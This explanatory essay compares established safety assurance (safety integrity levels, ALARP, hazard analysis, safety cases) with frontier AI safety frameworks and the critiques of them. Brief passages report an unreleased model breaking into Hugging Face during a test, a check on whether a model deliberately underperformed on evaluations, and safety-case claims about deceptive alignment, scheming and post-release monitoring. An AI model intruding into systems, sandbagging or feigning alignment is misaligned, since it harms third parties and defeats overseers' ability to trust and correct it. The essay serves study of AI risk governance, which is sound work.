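# The safety-engineering critique of frontier AI safety frameworks

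## What established safety assurance requires and what frontier safety frameworks contain

Safety assurance is the work of showing that the danger from a machine stays within limits set in advance, both before it enters service and for as long as it runs. Engineers developed versions of it over decades, often after accidents, in aviation, nuclear power, railways, chemical plants and weapons programmes. AI developers' practice is much newer. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable models have published policies on how they will identify, test for and limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. These policies have various names, but the general term is "frontier safety framework", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

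Established safety assurance and frontier safety frameworks share terms such as "safety case" and "risk threshold", and some safety and security engineers object to how AI developers use them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that developers have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives under the old names. The critics say these alternatives lack independent assessment, a defined use for the system being tested, and records linking each danger to evidence that someone has dealt with it. They conclude that general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data with no single application in mind, are unfit for safety-critical and military functions. Frontier safety researchers reply that such models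 need their own method.

### Assurance of a safety-critical system

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. One example is a chemical plant where two liquids react in a sealed vessel. If the cooling fails, the pressure rises and the vessel can burst. The owner wants to fit an automatic shutdown system with pressure sensors, a small computer and a valve that cuts off the feed.

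Engineers begin by specifying how and where a system will be used. They write down which liquids the vessel will hold, at what temperatures, how many people work nearby and who will maintain the equipment. These details matter because safety, in the engineer's sense, depends on a system's surroundings as much as on the system itself. Khlaaf and Myers West define it as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or hazardous way. The same computer and valve could protect one reaction well and be useless for another that runs faster than the valve can close. Designers of self-driving cars call the specified conditions of use, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, the operational design domain.

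Then they look for hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm in a system operating in a given setting, in this case overpressure in the vessel. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The owner can often lower the risk without removing the hazard. Better cooling makes a burst less likely, and moving the control room further away makes it less deadly, but the vessel still holds a dangerous reaction.

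Hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards and their causes, has several standard techniques. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. For each deviation this produces, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis takes each part that can break and traces the effects of its failure.

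Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a question for both engineers and the public. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or person is willing to bear, from the risk threshold, or risk acceptance criterion, which is the stated level above which someone must act and below which they may accept the risk. They take the distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept. He also held that in a democracy, technologists should only supply the numbers.

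British practice also requires owners to keep reducing risk once it is below the upper bound. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the owner must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding protection until the money, time or trouble required for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

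Once the criterion is set, engineers can calculate how reliable the shutdown must be. Suppose the owner decides that the vessel may burst at most once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 times a year. (The limit for any one hazard must be much stricter than the limit for the total, because a worker faces many hazards in a day.) Suppose also that the cooling fails once in five years and that the existing mechanical relief valve fails to open one time in 100. Without the shutdown, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The shutdown may therefore fail on at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005 of the occasions when it is needed, or one in 200.

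Functional safety standards sort such figures into four grades, the safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% to 1% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% to 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% to 0.001% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The shutdown needs SIL 2. (For functions that operate continuously, the same four grades are based on dangerous failures per hour instead.) The calculation holds only if the relief valve and the shutdown fail independently. If one blocked pipe can disable both, the engineers cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities, so part of hazard analysis is looking for such common causes.

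The SIL works differently for software, because a programming error causes the same failure every time the same conditions recur, whereas a valve wears out at a measurable rate. A higher SIL requires developers to use stricter methods to specify, write and test the code.

Safety assurance also requires traceability, which is a documented link from each hazard to a requirement, a design choice and the evidence that the system meets the requirement. In the plant's hazard log, the entry for overpressure links to a requirement that the feed valve close within four seconds of the pressure passing a set limit. That requirement links to the choice of two separately wired sensors, which links to the test records. Engineers can also follow the links backwards. When a supplier changes a sensor, they can use the links to find which tests are no longer valid.

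The tests fall under test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verifying the shutdown means checking that it meets its specification, for example that the valve closes in four seconds. Validating it means checking that it serves its purpose in its real setting. A valve that closes in four seconds, as specified, would still fail validation if the reaction runs away in three.

A safety case combines all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The top claim might be that the vessel is acceptably safe with these two liquids at this site. The safety case divides that claim into smaller ones about each hazard and each protection, until a test record or a calculation can support each one. It also states the assumptions on which the argument rests. Britain began to require safety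 cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Someone who did not write the case then judges it, which is called independent assessment. The standards require more separation between the assessor and the project when the danger is greater.

The work continues until the plant closes, because the shutdown's reliability depends partly on how often it is tested. For a simple device, the average probability of failure on demand is about half the rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by the time between tests. If such faults arise once in a million hours and technicians test the device every year (8,760 hours), the probability is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.44%, just under the vessel's 0.5% limit. If they test it only every second year, the probability doubles to 0.88% and the plant misses its target, even though the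 equipment is unchanged. Operators therefore log faults and near misses, and reopen the analysis when they change the process. They also plan the dismantling, which has its own hazards.

Most industries follow some version of this sequence, under their own standards. Three come up often in the dispute over AI:

- IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and the source of the SILs.
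- DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft. It has five levels, graded by what a failure would do to the aircraft, and at the highest the developers must meet 71 separate objectives.
- MIL-STD-882 is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Its approach, in a phrase that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, is "eliminating hazards, where possible, and minimizing risks where those hazards cannot be eliminated". Programmes rank each hazard by severity and probability, and the greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

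### Frontier safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September of that year and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. In May 2024, at a summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such a policy. Four more signed later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks began as voluntary, but laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

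Frontier safety frameworks differ a good deal, but most have the same components. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to do severe harm and how. For biological threats, this could be a person with some scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks an expert's know-how.

The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind explains this step most directly. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determine the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is the ability to give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nine of the twelve frameworks in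 METR's survey have thresholds of this sort.

Capability evaluations then test what the model can do, whatever product it ends up in. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how well it answered a public set of questions on laboratory biology. Evaluators have to draw out the model's full ability, because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to draw out full ability.

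If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards, which come in two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could run without the developer's restrictions. Deployment measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit what users can do with the model. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover weight security and all twelve cover deployment. Nine also set conditions for halting a release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development. The last part is governance, which covers who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the policy.

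The frameworks tie safeguards to a model's abilities, often without stating how much risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Under these criteria, a framework should state a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept, and use it to justify its thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no probability for it.

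Since that scoring, the three best-known frameworks have all changed or begun to change.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy the most. It announced version 3.0 in February (Anthropic, 2026) and on 2 December listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). Under earlier versions, the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two columns of safeguards, one for what the company plans to do by itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second column unilaterally, because it argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

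The columns appear alongside four thresholds. The first two concern known and novel chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth, automated research, is the most exact. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include such automation. The standard for safeguards, however, is qualitative. At the lowest weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

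Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each must cover the threats, evidence of the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its sabotage analysis as eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient.

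The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the second, of 15 April 2025. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. On 18 August 2026 the company announced a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Another, Astra, looked close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach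 that threshold. OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, at version 3.0 when METR surveyed it, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In September 2026, Google revised the framework and added tracked levels below some of the critical ones, so that a model reaches a formal marker before the critical level (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, shows the order of work for one model. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers threat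 modelling, the critical levels, the tracked levels, tests by outside organisations, and a check on whether the model had noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed.

None of the three frameworks began as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that they could develop into one, because a framework already contains the implicit argument that a model cannot cause a catastrophe because evaluations found no dangerous capability. For more capable models, the argument would have to rest instead on effective safeguards or on evidence that the model will not use its abilities to do catastrophic harm. OpenAI has begun working toward safety cases for its training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation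 or nuclear power. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had made safety cases part of its process, along with a review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release.

The table pairs each step of established assurance with the framework element closest to it in function. Paired items are not necessarily equivalent.

| Established assurance | Nearest counterpart in frontier safety frameworks |
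|---|---|
| Define the use and the operating setting | List of the models covered; threat models that describe likely misusers and routes to harm |
| Find the hazards and their causes | Threat modelling within chosen areas, such as biology and cybersecurity |
| Set the acceptable risk | Definition of severe harm; capability thresholds |
| Derive safety requirements, with a SIL where one applies | Security and deployment safeguards attached to each threshold |
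| Trace each hazard to evidence through TEVV | Capability evaluations and safeguard tests, with results in model reports |
| Argue the safety case | Anthropic's Risk Reports; OpenAI's safety cases for training |
| Submit it to independent assessment | Tests by outside organisations; external review of some reports; internal safety officers and boards |
| Monitor until retirement | Repeated evaluations, monitoring of use, incident response and updates to the framework |

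## The AI Now Institute's case that safety terms have been redefined

Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established methods while keeping their names. They warn that an official who has to approve a system may take a familiar term to mean that the supplier has met the established standard. They also argue that power is shifting from governments to developers. Governments have yet to agree how much risk from AI the public should bear, so developers who pick their own thresholds make that decision themselves, and talk of an arms race with China gives them a reason to accept more risk.

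The paper appeared in April 2025, but much of its method comes from work Khlaaf did over the previous three years, some of it at OpenAI. In that earlier work, Khlaaf accepted several things that the paper criticizes.

### From a hazard analysis at OpenAI to "safety revisionism"

In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model that writes computer code from instructions in plain English. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described how the company had looked for hazards in Codex. They began by testing what the model could do, and conceded that this order "may seem counter-intuitive", because engineers usually analyse a system whose abilities and ways of failing they already understand. The team tested first because nobody understood these well for a large language model.

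They graded instructions by difficulty, adapting measures that software engineers use for formal specifications. Codex handled instructions that related two or three variables but performed poorly on those that related four or more. It never correctly wrote code in which several processes had to run at once and stay synchronized.

The results fed into a hazard analysis of Codex as a service that outside users could call from their own programs. The team drew on MIL-STD-882, the US military standard, and gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They rewrote the severity categories, because the standard ones had no place for manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination. The combined rating determined what the company had to do:

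| Rating | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

One hazard was that a programmer would give Codex buggy code and Codex would add more bugs. The team rated this 2B. Controls such as automatic code checkers lowered the rating to 2C, which moved the hazard from "stop" to a decision for upper management. Another hazard was that a malicious group would use Codex to build the software for a weapons system. The team rated this 1E because Codex could not yet write anything beyond small, tightly specified pieces of code. The probability in that rating came directly from the capability test, and the team warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced.

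Much of this resembles a frontier safety framework. Khlaaf and colleagues tested capabilities first, listed alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches its users' intentions) among the sources of hazard, used red-teaming to check that controls worked, and left the company's own managers to accept some of the risk. The main difference is that they used the capability tests as an input to an analysis of one product, and measured where Codex fell short as well as what it could do. In a frontier safety framework, capability evaluation results trigger safeguards directly, and evaluators mostly check whether the model is too capable.

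By March 2023 Khlaaf was writing for Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) also criticised the Codex analysis, because its list of hazard sources was too general to lead anyone systematically to the hazards of a particular application. Khlaaf proposed defining an operational design domain for each use and analysing the hazards inside it. The paper also put more emphasis on terminology, warning that people who borrow a term without the rigour it implies can give others a false sense of safety. The 2025 paper repeats this warning almost unchanged, and Myers West and Khlaaf add an account of who gains from the confusion.

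In 2023 Khlaaf called failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis unsuitable for AI-based systems, because engineers developed them for hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates. But two years later Khlaaf and Myers West named both among the well-established activities that developers were wrongly replacing with red-teaming. Perhaps they meant that the techniques should be applied to the whole installation, including its sensors, networks and operators, rather than to the model alone. The 2023 paper does allow for that kind of use. But engineers would learn little from it about how the model itself fails, which is what red-teaming is supposed to find out.

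### The contested words

To an engineer, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant puts an AI model in charge of the feed valve and tells it to raise output. The model does as instructed, and the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers use "safety" to mean either alignment or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Both meanings concern what a model is meant to do or able to do, whereas the hazard in the plant comes from the effects of the model's actions in that particular setting.

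They argue that the narrower meaning also separates "safety" from reliability, availability and the other properties that keep critical systems running. They cite a February 2025 speech in which JD Vance, the US vice-president, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building things such as "reliable power plants" would. They reply that safety engineering is a large part of why power plants are reliable. This is a fair reply to Vance, but one speech is weak evidence that alignment research has discredited the word "safety".

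The distinction between safety and alignment is sound, but the two are related. A misaligned model can cause harm, which is why the Codex team put alignment on its list. And a frontier safety framework that addresses a model helping someone make a pathogen is addressing harm to the surroundings, as an engineer would. The critics' point holds against anyone who thinks an aligned model needs no further safety work.

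In systems engineering, "capability" means the ability to carry out a specified course of action under a set of requirements. AI developers use the word for whatever a model turns out to be able to do, without reference to requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a capability in this second sense is neither a hazard nor a failure mode. For example, a high score on questions about laboratory biology does not identify a user, a system or an accident. They accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, and cite the Codex analysis as an example, but they criticize developers and governments for now offering these evaluations in place of a safety assessment.

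Under the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, staff would set a "robustness target" on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West say this has the order backwards. In the chemical plant, the limit on bursts came first, the engineers derived the shutdown's target from it, and the safety case then argued that the shutdown met the target. If the people who write the case may also choose the target, they can choose one that the system already meets. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that Google listed the safety case as a mitigation. They describe a safety case as the work of finding out how a system could do harm and showing that the mitigations are enough.

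Google had changed this by the time the criticism appeared. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, had staff develop safeguards, assess them in a safety case, and submit the case to a company governance body before general release. Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept the review. These changes corrected the order of the steps, but Google still judges its own safety case.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, and criticise the idea of an "affirmative case" that models will not autonomously try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They ask what "undermine", "autonomously" and "catastrophe" mean, and what probability the claim implies. Without a figure, an assessor cannot judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Khlaaf and Myers West also see no need for a new kind of case to make up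 for bias in the old one, because engineers already write "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong, into safety cases and then have to answer them.

"Red-teaming" has changed its meaning the most visibly. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and respond. AI developers use the word for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf observed in 2023 that this doesn't test anyone's response, and suggested "boundary testing" or "stress testing", which are engineers' terms for trying extreme inputs to find unknown failures. The 2025 paper adds that testers can't tell which outputs would matter unless they have a particular setting in mind, and that attackers keep getting past the resulting safeguards. Those are good reasons to distrust the practice as evidence of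 safety. The objection to the name is weaker, because security specialists took "red team" from military exercises and the Codex team used it in the AI developers' sense.

The last term, "threshold", matters most. In safety engineering, a threshold is a level of risk, whereas a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks, depending on who can use them and what barriers prevent harm. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, does not specify how many expected deaths the company considers acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a substitute for a risk threshold. Models fail in hard-to-predict ways that people do not, so an equal error rate would not mean an equal risk.

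AI Now's example of a risk threshold, the safety integrity level (SIL), is not quite right, because engineers derive a SIL from a risk threshold that someone has already set. "SIL 2" on its own doesn't specify how many deaths the public will tolerate. The slip is a little awkward because AI Now accuses developers of blurring the difference between setting a threshold and proving that a system meets it.

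### Starr's premise and the nuclear precedent

The argument about thresholds rests on Starr's premise that technologists should supply the numbers but not make the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr regarded technical experts who do both as the mark of an autocratic society. Developers who set their own thresholds would fit that description.

Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On the individual scale, each further day of disability for the same person counts as a greater loss than the day before, so one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each. On a purely societal scale, only the total number of days matters, so the two losses are equal. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations tended towards the societal scale, and that democracies used a mixture of the two. Khlaaf and Myers West see the military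 emphasis of US AI policy as a move towards the societal scale.

Regulators today use "societal risk" in a different sense, to mean the chance of a single event that kills many people, and democracies worry about it a great deal. In 1980, a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed trial safety goals that gave large accidents extra weight. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee used a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Applied as an exponent, this makes 100 deaths in one accident count as 100^1.2, or about 250, while 100 accidents with one death each count as 100. The 2025 critique mentions both senses of "societal", and a reader could easily confuse them. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on mass-casualty events, but that focus is not autocratic.

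The critique also repeats an earlier arithmetical error. Starr proposed a design target below the upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A footnote gives this target as 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million, and 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷. The mistake goes back to the abstract of Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, and the NRC history repeats it. Starr described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. If that risk is around one in a million a year, a common estimate, then 10⁻⁸ is the intended figure and the conversion is wrong.

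The source of Starr's numbers matters more to the question of who should decide than a factor of ten in the design target. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a comment on Starr's earlier work, noted that an analyst can learn what risks a society accepts either by surveying people or by studying recorded statistics. Starr's upper bound came from everyday life, and no public body had deliberated over it. Starr is also an odd authority to cite for keeping industry away from thresholds. He worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research organisation, and according to the NRC history the proposal relied heavily on companies' economic self-interest. A company anxious to protect its investment in a reactor might demand more safety than the public would. The regulator would check that companies acted in their own interest and set rules for measures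 that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote siting.

The NRC's actual process is a better precedent for the critics. The agency held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published proposed goals for comment in 1982, began a trial of a revised set in 1983, and issued the final policy in 1986. Under the 1983 version, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an explanatory web page from What is Nuclear, puts the resulting limit at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. That is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound and 50 times looser than a design target of 10⁻⁸, so the public process did not simply adopt the expert's numbers.

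Agreeing on a tolerable level of nuclear risk was also slow. Congress required "adequate protection" from reactors in 1954 without defining it, and for decades regulators licensed plants without directly addressing how safe they had to be. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that agreeing on a tolerance can take years or decades. The nuclear case therefore does not show that a society must set a numerical risk limit before a technology is used. A stronger contrast with AI is that reactor builders needed a public body's permission in the meantime, whereas the frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies.

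Some of Starr's contemporaries doubted that experts could supply numbers free of value judgements. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, wrote in *Risk*, a collection edited by Kunreuther (1982), that risk assessment would always contain strong "trans-scientific" elements, his term for questions that look scientific but that science cannot answer. The Codex analysis, for example, required a decision about whether discrimination belonged in the same severity category as injury, which no experiment could have settled. If Weinberg was right, outsiders should examine how developers estimate risks as well as how much risk they accept.

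### The words and the missing work

Terms often change meaning when they move between fields, and safety engineering's own terms are less uniform than its critics' complaint suggests. Khlaaf noted that "failure", "error" and "fault" have no consistent meanings across standards and industries. Machine-learning researchers have long used "validation" for checking a model on data kept out of its training, which is a different task from checking that a valve protects a vessel. Khlaaf and colleagues also changed the standard severity categories, and explained why. A new meaning becomes dangerous when somebody relies on the old one. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that this could happen to officials who approve military systems. The warning is plausible but is so far a prediction, since they do not cite an official who approved a system because the words "safety case" were misleading.

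The AI Now Institute's claim that safety work is missing does not depend on the vocabulary. If Google had called its 2024 procedure a "robustness review", nobody could have accused the company of misusing a term, but the procedure would still have lacked a risk criterion from outside the company and a hazard analysis of a particular system in use.

Developers have partly addressed the complaint about words, through Google's reordering and OpenAI's admission that rigorous safety cases for training will be hard to make. An admission like this makes a borrowed term much less misleading, because it warns readers not to assume the term's original guarantee. The warning offers less protection now that safety cases are part of OpenAI's approval process, where people will rely on them.

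Less has changed in the work that the critics said was missing. The numbered claims in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report are far more specific than the sentence the critics attacked, and answer part of the complaint about vagueness. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still states its standard for safeguards in words rather than numbers, and OpenAI still attaches no probability to severe harm. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so the objection based on Starr's premise still applies almost in full.

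The demand for a number is hard to meet, for reasons Khlaaf described in a 2023 paper. Engineers cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they do those of control equipment, because the failures are too new and too variable. The methods that give confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not transfer easily either, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf called estimating these probabilities an open problem and left it outside the paper's scope. A developer who published a precise figure might therefore be guessing. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that this difficulty does not excuse developers from established risk thresholds, and that a system that cannot meet them should stay out of safety-critical and defence work. Developers have instead used capability tests to decide which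 safeguards a model needs.

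## The case from dependability and system-safety engineers

Other assurance specialists agree with much of AI Now's criticism, and some have worked with its staff, but they disagree with it and with one another about what to do. Researchers at the University of York want to repair frontier safety cases. Two computer scientists with long experience of critical software want engineers to build checks around a model instead of depending on it to behave well. A researcher at Delft University of Technology doubts that a general-purpose model can be safe in any meaningful sense.

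### Safety cases that cover a model's whole life

Since 2024, AI developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and independent researchers have sketched safety cases for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this work influential and valuable, and want to build on it. They object that it justifies safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation but leaves out most of what engineers in those industries do. That record supports using safety cases for AI only if the engineers' methods are used too.

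Their main objection is that the sketches start the safety argument too late. As they read them, a developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing dangerous in it. Aircraft makers also run tests, for example of what a bird strike does to a propeller, but their case for an aircraft rests mainly on decisions they made throughout its design. For an AI model, such decisions include what to remove from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning nobody can read. By the time training ends, it is too late to change them. The York authors also dispute a suggestion that a developer's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. They think it matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

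This objection is somewhat weaker than it was. The UK institute, AISI, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in "a particular training or deployment context". The York survey covered version 2.0 of Google's framework and a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI has since begun work on safety cases for training runs. Feakins and colleagues want a single argument that starts before training and continues until the model is retired, which is still more than a case for one training run.

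They also find faults in the sketches' arguments. In a template for showing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Every safety case has some claims that rest directly on evidence, so the problem here must be the size of the gap between the evidence and the claim. A test result can support the claim that a model failed certain hacking tasks, but to conclude that there is "no risk", the developer also has to explain why those tasks represent real attacks and why attackers could not get more out of the model than the testers did.

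Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is weaker. One early paper suggested that regulators read a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. But they also say that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is poor evidence against using both. Engineers already include possible objections, called defeaters, in safety cases, and an opposing case from a separate team would serve much the same purpose.

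To show what they want instead, the authors give an example in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety case as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Notes beside the goal define its terms, such as "catastrophic impact", which covers large-scale, irreversible physical damage from malicious use or a widespread loss of control. The developer specifies the operational context, and the suggestions include public access through a programming interface and use in critical transport infrastructure.

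The argument then divides by hazardous event. Feakins and colleagues develop two. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer would also have to argue separately that the list of events is complete. For each event, the claim is that the developer has controlled the risk sufficiently, and this divides again into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. These are some of the claims at the bottom of the tree, with the evidence the authors have in mind:

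| Hazardous event | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Supervising the steps of the model's reasoning in training made its stated reasoning more faithful | An X% increase in faithfulness |
| Deceptive alignment | Study of the model's internal workings showed when it recognises that it is being tested | Signs of recognition in under X% of examples |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy, measured against human reviewers |
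| CBRN output | Steps before training limited what the model could produce | Filtering the training data cut harmful outputs by X% compared with earlier models |
| CBRN output | Written rules and automated oversight limit dangerous answers | More than X hours of red-teaming before anyone got past them |
| CBRN output | Identity checks keep malicious users away from relevant content | Records showing that only identified organisations or researchers could retrain the model |
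| CBRN output | Monitoring after release detects dangerous output | A control rate of X% |

The tree provides the traceability that AI Now finds missing. If the developer changes the data filter, for example, a reader can see which claims are no longer supported.

Each X is a placeholder in the original, and nothing in the tree determines how large or small it has to be. "Sufficiently controlled" has the same gap that AI Now found in Anthropic's first policy. Several of the figures are also relative. If a filter halves the number of dangerous answers, the remaining risk still depends on how many people ask and what they can do with a reply. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. An engineer would still have to estimate how often such behaviour leads to harm in use.

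Extinction is harder to handle when risk is calculated as probability multiplied by severity. If its severity is infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance is an infinite risk. The paper acknowledges this and turns to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the British rule that lets an owner stop adding protection once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate. A fixed upper limit on the probability of extinction would avoid the problem, but someone would have to set it.

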